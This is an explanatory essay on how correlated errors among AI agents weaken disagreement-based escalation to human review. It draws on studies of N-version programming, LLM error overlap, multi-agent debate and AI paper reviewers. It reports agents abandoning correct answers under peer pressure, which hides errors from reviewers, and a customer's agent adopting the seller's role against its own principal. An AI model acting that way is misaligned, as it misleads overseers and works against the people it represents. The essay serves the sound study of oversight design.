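Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the majority's output wins. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

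Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one person's slip more easily than a common misconception, so that the faults left after testing are disproportionately shared. If the same is true of AI agents, testing each agent thoroughly will remove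 many of the errors that would have caused disagreements, but fewer of the shared ones.

Proponents of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had found the same dependence among 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics favoured. They also explained that seemingly unrelated faults can make programs fail together, so comparing the faults doesn't show whether the failures are independent. They had not concluded that voting is useless. In their experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote of three.

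Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote 69 programs from the original specification, in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

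Voting still helped, though less than the averages suggest. Single programs failed 387 times on average and trios 131 times, but without one very poor program the single-program average would have been 173. In a trio, two programs could outvote a third that had an unusual fault. 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting did little good when at least two programs in a trio had the common fault, and the worst trios failed 419 times.

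### How much language models' errors overlap

Two wrong agents always agree on a yes-or-no question. When there are more possible answers, they may make different mistakes, and comparing their answers will then reveal the conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models make the same mistake. The study used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a public comparison of language models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

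Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so disagreement could become less useful as models improve. If new versions of A and B halve their error rates to 5% while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, disputed claims fall from 1,080 to 285, but shared errors fall only from 460 to 358. Disagreement with B then reveals 29% of A's errors instead of 54%, and most of the two agents' remaining errors do not reach reviewers.

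Ding found similar overlap between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, compared with 27–38% expected by chance. Each figure is based on only 12 to 15 questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys.

Errors in forecasting appear to overlap even more. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But error here is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. The figure therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for shared errors.

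### Nine judges and about two votes

The effective number of votes expresses correlation as the size of an equally informative panel of independent agents. Averaging k independent votes of equal variance divides that variance by k. If the average correlation between the votes' errors is ρ̄, the divisor is smaller:

Effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

If the errors of agents A and B have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, the two agents are worth 2/1.4 ≈ 1.4 independent votes. Adding more agents with the same correlation raises the total toward 1/ρ = 2.5 votes, but never above it.

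Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

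The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Disagreement was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the 681 disputed pairs, which accounted for about 250 of its 280 errors. A company that escalated every dispute would have caught most of the errors, but people would have had to review more than two thirds of the cases.

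People often disagreed about these sentence pairs too. At least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not share. But this doesn't explain all of the correlation, because even on those 179 pairs, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

### When every agent is wrong

With three or more agents, knowing every pair's correlation exactly is not enough to determine the number of unanimous errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for the all-models-wrong rate, the share of cases on which no model is right. In the insurance example, suppose agents A, B and C each make 1,000 errors, and every pair has a correlation of 0.4 and so shares 460 errors. All three agents might share the same 460 errors, or each shared error might belong to only two agents,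 leaving none common to all three.

| Agents that are wrong | Errors shared two at a time | Errors shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,380 claims | 7,920 claims |
| One | 240 | 1,620 |
| Two | 1,380 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 460 |

A panel of agents that works well for majority voting can be a poor one for deciding what people should review. Whether three agents share errors in pairs or all together, they disagree on 1,620 claims, so reviewers see a queue of the same length. That queue contains every mistake if the agents share errors in pairs, but misses 460 if all three share them. A company that settled disagreements by majority vote would still do better with the panel where all three share errors, since the vote would leave 460 errors instead of 1,380.

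Chen measured the all-models-wrong rate in pools of current models.

| Task | Models | Cases on which every model was wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate science, open answers | – | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

If a system always picks one of the models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong, whatever rule it uses to choose. For the mathematics questions, a standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this share would be only 2.1%. The statistical predictions were accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated the share as the pool grew.

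How often every model failed depended heavily on the question format. All 79 open-answer science questions also had multiple-choice versions, and at least one model answered almost all of those correctly. In a large pool, some model is likely to pick the right letter by luck. The models in a panel that looks safe on a multiple-choice test may therefore all fail when they have to write out an answer.

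These rates set an upper limit on unanimous errors, because models can all be wrong in different ways. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs but gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them. On the other 22, disagreement would have alerted a reviewer, who would have had to reject every model's label. The rates may also include marking errors, because every model appears to have failed if the answer key is wrong or a grading program rejects a correct answer.

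### Making agents less alike

Building a panel from different companies' models may do little to stop its members from accepting the same false statements. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true, and counted how often two models' probes accepted the same false statement. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false statements only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing the pairs it plans to use than by counting how many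 families they come from.

The formula suggests why the benefit was so small. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the statements, and at that error rate the chance overlap p₁p₂ accounts for about half of the shared errors, which lower correlation does not reduce. Lowering the correlation helps more when the agents are more accurate. If A and B are each wrong on 10% of claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 424 to 334. This reduction assumes that the new agent is as accurate as the one it replaces. If the new agent is wrong on 15% of claims, the pair shares 429 errors, so the benefit disappears, and the review queue grows from 1,152 claims to 1,643.

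Other attempts at variety also did little to reduce shared errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference, while asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Ron and colleagues' programs included 158 pairs from different coding tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor differences in human programmers' development environments would probably not reduce shared failures much.

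In all these experiments, the agents worked from the same question or specification. Giving agents different evidence addresses another cause of shared error. If A and B both read only the householder's account of a burst pipe, a misleading account can lead both to the same wrong conclusion, even if different companies built them. An agent that reads the plumber's invoice, or a tool that looks up the property's earlier claims, can also be wrong, but for different reasons.

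Such a check doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. Suppose it flags 70% of the 460 claims on which A and B are both wrong, and 5% of the 8,460 on which both are right. It then catches 322 errors and raises 423 false alarms. Reviewing all 745 claims costs 8,940 and prevents losses of 161,000. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones, particularly on the claims that A and B both get wrong. A check that catches 70% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer of these shared errors if the claims are simply harder. Agents that see different evidence will also have disputes that disappear once they all have the full file, so they should answer separately first and compare documents afterwards. If they read each other's answers too early, discussion can lead them to agree on a wrong answer they would otherwise have disputed.

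### Contradictions that need no answer key

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask models about each one separately. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so two models that each accept both statements must share an error. Their rate of shared errors is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

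Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, and both accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true statement, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and can't be told apart from correct ones without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues call such a case a shared flip, and prove that no analysis of the unlabelled verdicts can count shared flips without further assumptions.

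How much the method finds depends on the models. Many models tended to answer yes to everything, which makes contradictions easy to find. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, contradictions revealed 30–78% of the errors two models shared, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8–37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% were false. Probes trained on both statements in each pair rarely contradicted themselves, so the check missed most of their shared errors on those datasets.

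An insurer could ask its agents separately whether the policy covers a claim and whether the policy excludes it. An agent that answers yes to both contradicts itself and needs attention. But if A and B have overlooked the corrosion in the plumber's invoice, they will consistently answer that the policy covers the leak and does not exclude it. The check is therefore better at catching careless or unstable answers than firm misconceptions. The two questions also have to be true opposites, because a badly worded pair can make correct answers look contradictory.

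### Random audits of agreed cases

The most direct way to find hidden errors is to have people review a random sample of the cases on which the agents agreed. If A and B have an error correlation of 0.4, they agree on 8,920 claims and are wrong on 460 of them. A random audit of 300 agreed claims costs 3,600 and should find about 15 errors, compared with about 4 if the agents' errors were independent. From those 15 errors, the company could estimate with 95% confidence that between about 3% and 8% of agreed claims, or roughly 270 to 710, are wrong.

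This result can change whether the company should review claims on which the agents agree. A review costs 12 and a wrong decision 500, so reviewing an agreed claim pays for itself when the chance of an error exceeds 12/500, or 2.4%. At the 1.2% rate that independent errors produce, skipping review makes sense. At 5.2%, the expected loss on an agreed claim is 26, more than twice the cost of a review, so under these assumptions the company should review agreed claims too until it has better agents or an independent check.

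A large enough audit that finds no errors is also informative. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Chen uses a slightly more cautious version of this calculation to estimate how often all models are wrong, and gets an upper limit of 3% from the 130 multiple-choice questions, each of which at least one model answered correctly.

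Auditors can find more errors per review if they choose the most suspicious cases. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted statements by how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict. Of the top 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Classifiers trained on known shared errors did well on similar data but often poorly on new datasets, where some performed worse than chance. Ranking is a good way to choose extra cases for review, but it cannot replace the random sample, because the error rate among cases chosen as suspicious is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

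The auditor also needs better information than the agents had. A person who reads the same misleading claim form may well make the same mistake, and the audit will then record a shared error as a correct decision. For some sampled claims, the insurer could call the plumber or send an assessor. This costs more than 12, but only sampled claims need it.

Random audits are practical for error rates of around 1%, but not for systems that must almost never fail. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean reviews. Butler and Finelli make this objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare.

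## What happens to disagreement when agents discuss their answers

When agents discuss their answers, an agent that overlooked something may read another's reasons and correct itself, or a mistaken agent may persuade the others to abandon the right answer. Either way, the agents usually agree more after the discussion than before it. A system that counts votes after a discussion will therefore tend to find fewer disagreements than one that counts them beforehand, even if the answers are no better.

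### How a debate runs, round by round

In multi-agent debate, agents read each other's answers over several rounds and may revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues set out a widely copied version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran it as follows:

1. In round 0, each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning in up to 100 words.
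2. In round 1, each agent receives the other agents' responses as advice and answers the same question again.
3. Later rounds repeat this with the newest responses.
4. After the last round, a vote or similar rule turns the agents' answers into one result.

In the kitchen floor claim, agents A and B answer "pay" in round 0, while C answers "refuse" because the plumber's invoice mentions corrosion. The vote entropy is 0.92 bits. In round 1, A and B might check the invoice and switch to "refuse", or C might switch to "pay" because the other two agree. Entropy falls to 0 in both cases, so a system that uses only the final answers cannot determine whether A and B corrected a mistake or C dropped its objection.

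A workflow can measure disagreement before, during or after discussion. Before discussion, it compares answers that the agents reached separately, which is the situation that the formulas for error correlation describe. During discussion, it can track which agents change their answers between rounds, and whose answers they move towards. After discussion, it can detect only the disputes that the agents failed to settle. These may be hard cases that deserve a person's attention, but they no longer include the cases in which a correct agent gave in.

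Yao and colleagues sort the state of a debate into four types. The agents may be unanimous and right, unanimous and wrong, split with at least one of them right, or split with all of them wrong. For human review, the most harmful change is from a split that includes the right answer to unanimous error, because the votes no longer prompt a review in which the reviewer would have seen the right answer as one of the options.

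### Debate or vote

Compared with a single agent, a debate adds more agents and an exchange of arguments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of the two by comparing debates with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The vote alone accounted for most of the gain over a single agent.

They also explained this mathematically, using a model in which agents update their beliefs by counting one another's answers. The debate is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. To see why in a simpler model, suppose k of n agents are right, and in the next round every agent copies an answer picked at random from the last round. Each agent is then right with probability k/n, so the expected number of right agents is n × k/n = k, the same as before. Some debates drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but on average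 discussion doesn't make the agents more accurate.

Under these assumptions, discussion can be less accurate than an immediate vote. If three of five agents are right, a majority vote gives the right answer, but if the agents copy each other at random until they all agree, they settle on the right answer only 60% of the time. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, an immediate vote is right 84% of the time, while copying until everyone agrees is right 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

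The argument depends on agents responding to how many others hold an answer and not to how good the arguments are. If agents can recognise a sound argument, wrong agents will switch more readily than right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right, c the chance that a wrong answer becomes right in a round, and w the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. The share of right answers changes by:

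(1 − a)c − aw

Discussion therefore raises average accuracy only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). For agents that are right 60% of the time, corrections must be more than 1.5 times as likely as corruptions. For agents that are right 90% of the time, like those in the insurance example, they must be more than nine times as likely, because the agents start with nine right answers for every wrong one. To be worth using, the debate must also be more accurate than a vote on the first answers, which takes less compute.

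In some of Yao and colleagues' results, debate clearly beat a single agent. They tested two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense. Each debate had five rounds. The mixed group had two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, and is compared with the better of the two models working alone.

| Test and models | One agent | Two debating | Three debating |
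|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| MMLU Pro, Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| MMLU Pro, mixed | 66.5% | 65.8% | 73.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, mixed | 85.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% |

Two agents gained almost nothing from debating, and on CommonsenseQA they did worse than one agent. Three agents gained up to 6.5 percentage points on MMLU Pro. This fits the explanation that the gains come from voting, since a majority vote needs at least three agents. But the comparison didn't include a vote on the agents' answers before the debate, so the exchange of reasons may also have contributed.

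Better evidence for discussion might come from systems that control what each agent reads. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DEAR. After each round, it measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One trained program then chooses which peers each agent reads, and another adjusts how much randomness the agent uses in its next answer. Both learn from a reward for correct final answers. Wu and colleagues report that DEAR achieved better results than earlier debate methods on four mathematical and four question-answering tasks, and used fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process.

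Choi, Zhu and Li's martingale argument assumes that nothing pushes the exchange towards right answers. DEAR's training does push it that way, so DEAR is consistent with their mathematics. It does limit their conclusion to unguided debate, rather than all communication between agents. A company that wants to use a system like DEAR needs past cases with known answers, and should compare the system with a vote as well as with other debates.

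### Agents that give up correct answers

Yao and colleagues studied debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. Depending on the models and the test, 55–86% of these debates with two agents and 27–52% with three failed to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. They call this "disagreement collapse", but the figures include debates in which the agents still disagreed at the end. Those disagreements would reach a reviewer, so the share of debates in which discussion hid an error is lower than these percentages.

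To find out why agents gave up right answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how much each agent echoed others without reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during disagreements. The correlation is partly built in, because the researchers told the model to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. It still suggests that many of the changes came without a convincing argument.

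They then tried to control the behaviour with prompts on an eight-point scale, from a "troublemaker" that prioritises independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Two Qwen peacemakers did worst on CommonsenseQA, at 82.0%. The best of the 45 combinations reached 83.9%, still below the 85.5% that one Qwen agent achieved alone.

An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks it to reconsider. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used two controls to separate this effect from peer influence. Teams of ten identical agents, using small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered difficult mathematics and science questions. In the debates, each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice after reading the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of nine peers. In the first control, the agents revised their answers without seeing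 any peers' work. In the second, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

Debate was no more accurate than solitary revision in any configuration, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst cases, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and peers' reasoning led them to abandon correct answers at a rate of 70%. Conformity was high even when agents saw only two peers. The most common answer is often right, so adopting it isn't necessarily a mistake, but here it didn't make debate more accurate than solitary revision.

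The teams also discarded correct answers. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever any agent has produced it, would have been up to 32.3 percentage points more accurate than the final vote. Some of this gap is unavoidable because it includes lucky guesses. The main experiment covered 1,017 mathematics problems with one model, but the tests of the other two models used samples of 100 questions, with margins of error of up to 9.8 points. Larger models, or teams with different roles, might behave differently.

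A related problem occurs when one agent takes on another's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between customers' agents and sellers' agents. In one, a customer's agent booking a hotel room began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Agents took on the other's role in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of business, typically after seven or more turns. About 93% of all the conversations still ended in a completed transaction, so the problem did not show up in completion rates. Requiring structured responses at certain points reduced the problem to 9% of conversations.

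These agents were negotiating, not answering the same question, so the rates do not carry over to a panel. The risk is still relevant to workflows with specialised checkers. A fraud agent that discusses a claim at length with a payout agent may start helping to get the claim paid. The insurer would then lose the fraud agent's objection even though neither agent had found new evidence.

### Changing an answer without changing the reasoning behind it

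*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether agents that give in to their peers have abandoned their earlier reasoning. It used questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Each agent first answered alone and continued only if it was right. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

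In one variation, Ni and Zou hid the agent's first answer from it. In another, they skipped the first answer, so the agent answered only after its peers. The table gives the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
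| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the four models resisted much better when they could see their earlier answers. The last column is the most relevant to workflows in which agents speak in turn. These agents could answer the questions correctly on their own, but 43–77% of them gave the wrong answer when three others had given it first. Therefore, if an agent has already read other agents' answers, its first recorded answer is not independent.

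A single peer changed an agent's answer only 0–10% of the time. Three peers who named both the wrong country and the wrong capital were about as persuasive as three who named only the wrong capital, or more so. Peers who named the right country but the wrong capital were the least persuasive. Three of the models never adopted the peers' wrong answer on questions about capitals, and most of the conformity came from questions about more obscure facts, such as where a person was born or studied.

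Ni and Zou then looked for the intermediate fact inside the models as they gave their second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. They measured how often the original intermediate fact appeared among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place or institution. For agents that had given in while their first answer was visible, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. When the first answer was hidden, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.43 for all four models.

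So an agent may say "Rome" while its internal activity still represents Spain. The model may be working out the country again each time it reads the question, so this doesn't prove that the agent privately believes the answer is Madrid. But in the two Qwen models, the retained fact could still influence the answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened its internal signal, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of trials with the smaller model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

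A review system that counts how many agents agree at the end of a discussion can overestimate how many have abandoned their original reasoning. Reading the models' internal activity isn't yet a good substitute for using their stated answers. When three copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on internal signals was no more accurate after the first exchange than a vote on the stated answers. Reading internal activity also requires access that most commercial providers don't give their customers.

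Free debates also produced much less conformity than the scripted ones. In these debates, which covered up to 200 facts that each model knew, 29 Llama agents switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one, compared with two to six agents for each of the other models. Real peers seldom all make the same mistake about something the agent knows, so the rates in the table reflect unusually strong pressure to conform.

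Agents can also abandon correct answers for reasons other than conformity. The accuracy of the majority vote for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 78% after one round of discussion to 30% after the next. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop.

### AI reviewers who read each other's reviews

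Conformity can also occur on tasks without a simple answer key. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. As at a real conference, panels of up to eight models from different families reviewed the papers independently, considered the responses to their reviews and discussed the papers before an area chair, who oversees the reviewers, made a decision. The study compared the results at each stage with the recorded judgments of human reviewers.

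Individual AI reviewers' scores matched human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores matched each other. But eight models combined scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Together, the models still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

The later stages did not correct the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but came no closer to the human ratings. An editor who measured disagreement by the spread of the final scores would have trusted the panel more without having better reason to. Mueller tested six remedies, including more varied models, reminders about missed weaknesses and instructions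 to resist conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

The errors also affected the decisions. Newsroom America reports that nine AI decision-makers disagreed with the conferences' decisions on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read the human ones. All nine recommended accepting one rejected paper after reading AI reviews, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human reviews. Some of this difference is expected, because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews. The study also measured agreement with people, who can be wrong about a paper, and its main count of missed weaknesses did not credit the AI reviewers for valid problems that only they found.

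Human discussions can have the same effect. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites Pier and colleagues' study of panels that assessed research grants. Members of a panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less with each other. If discussion had mainly helped each panel recognise the better proposals, agreement between panels should also have increased. A company can run the same check on AI agents by giving the same sample of cases to two separate panels of agents and comparing the panels' verdicts before and after discussion.

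### Information that only one agent has

Discussion is most valuable when agents have different evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which every group member knows the facts that favour a poor choice, while the facts that favour the best choice are spread among the members. The group has to share those facts to find the best choice. The benchmark HiddenBench gives these tasks to groups of language-model agents. The groups did much worse than single agents that had all the information, so the difficulty lay largely in sharing and using the facts.

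Independent first answers don't solve this problem. Suppose all three insurance agents have a claim form that describes a sudden leak. Agent A also has a photograph of an old damp stain, B has a water bill that has been rising for months, and C has an invoice that mentions a worn seal. Each clue alone is too weak to justify refusing the claim, so all three answer "pay" and the disagreement signal is zero, even though the clues together make a slow leak likely.

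The agents should therefore share their evidence before their answers. Each agent can first answer alone and list the facts it used. The system can then give every agent the combined list, without the others' answers, and ask again. If A, B and C now answer "refuse", the change came from the evidence, because no agent knew what the others had concluded. If they still disagree, they can then debate.

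### What to record

A workflow that lets agents debate should save their first answers and use those to decide what goes to review. In the insurance example with an error correlation of 0.4, A and B disagree on 1,080 claims. Suppose they debate these and agree on 900, getting 720 right and 180 wrong. The company saves 10,800 by avoiding 900 reviews at 12 each, but the 180 wrong decisions cost 90,000. The agents would have to get at least 97.6% of the settled claims right for the savings to cover the cost of their errors, assuming as before that a human reviewer is always right. A company can estimate how often its own agents agree on a wrong answer by checking a sample of settled disputes.

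If nobody has time to review the disputed claims, debate may still be useful for resolving them automatically, because being right on 80% of settled disputes is much better than tossing a coin. The agents' first answers remain valuable because an auditor can use them to find the claims on which the agents once disagreed.

For each case, the record should include:

- each agent's first answer, its reasons and the documents it had read
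- whether the agent had seen any other agent's answer by then
- every later change, with the round and the answers the agent had just read
- any new fact or corrected calculation that the agent gave as its reason for changing

An agent's explanation for changing its answer may be a rationalisation, so the system should test it in cases that matter enough. It can give a fresh copy of the agent the new fact without the other agents' verdicts. Suppose C changes from "refuse" to "pay" and cites a second invoice showing that the corroded pipe was in another room. Given that invoice, the copy should also answer "pay". If it still answers "refuse", C probably changed its answer to match the other agents', and the claim should go to a reviewer with C's original objection attached.

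## Deciding which disagreements go to a person

A case is worth sending to a person when the harm that review is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of reviewing it. Disagreement between the agents helps estimate the chance of an error, but the decision also depends on how much harm the error would do and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### The cost rule

Suppose a workflow has a proposed decision for a case, such as the majority's answer. Let s be the chance that this decision is wrong, and r the chance that a reviewer would get the same case wrong. An error costs L and a review costs c. Acting on the proposed decision costs sL on average. Escalating costs c + rL, because the company pays for the review and still bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

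(s − r) × L > c

Dividing by L turns this into a threshold for the chance of an error: s > r + c/L.

The rule comes from Chow's work on the reject option, which lets a program decline to answer. Chow's 1970 version sets a fixed penalty for declining and doesn't account for what happens afterwards. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the program should answer a yes-or-no question only when its confidence is above 80%. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with a fallible expert, in which the program hands over a case if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

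In the insurance example, where a review costs 12 and an error costs 500, a review by a perfect reviewer is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2.4%. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, that threshold rises to 4.4%. When two agents disagree and a coin toss would otherwise settle the claim, the chance of an error is 50%, so a review saves (0.50 − 0.02) × 500 = 240 on average. When three independent agents split two to one, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and a review saves 40 on average, which is still well above its cost.

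When A and B agree on a claim, the benefit of a review is closer to its cost. With an error correlation of 0.4, 5.2% of these decisions are wrong, so a review saves about 16. If the reviewer were wrong 3% of the time, it would save only 11, and the company would do better not to review these claims.

The reviewer's error rate has to come from cases like the one under review. Someone who is wrong on 2% of all claims may be wrong much more often on disputed ones, because claims that are hard for the agents may be hard for a person too. If the agents' decision has a 50% chance of being wrong and the reviewer's has a 48% chance, a review lowers the chance of error by only 2 percentage points. That saves 10, which is less than the review costs.

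*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. But the insurer only needs to know which side of 4.4% a claim falls on, and mistakes near the threshold cost little. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the penalty for handing over the wrong cases depends on the difference between the two error probabilities. For example, reviewing a claim with a 4% chance of error costs 12 and saves 10 on average, a loss of 2. To estimate these chances, the insurer can group past claims by how the agents disagreed and have people check a sample from each group.

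### Actions that cannot be undone

An insurer can often correct a wrong payment by reclaiming the money, or a wrong refusal by allowing an appeal. Suppose the workflow instead decides whether a contractor should tear out the kitchen floor, which would destroy the evidence of how long the pipe had been leaking. If a wrong demolition decision costs 5,000, the threshold falls to 2% + 12/5,000 = 2.24%. A 3% chance of error would be acceptable for the payment but not for the demolition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case, so one workflow can apply different thresholds to different actions.

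However much an error costs, the threshold never falls below the reviewer's error rate. At 50,000 per error, the threshold is 2.02% and the price of the review hardly matters, so the company needs a more accurate reviewer. Suppose an assessor who visits the house costs 150 and is wrong 0.5% of the time. If the proposed decision has a 3% chance of being wrong, acting on it without review costs 1,500 on average. Including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, an ordinary review costs 1,012 on average and the assessor costs 400.

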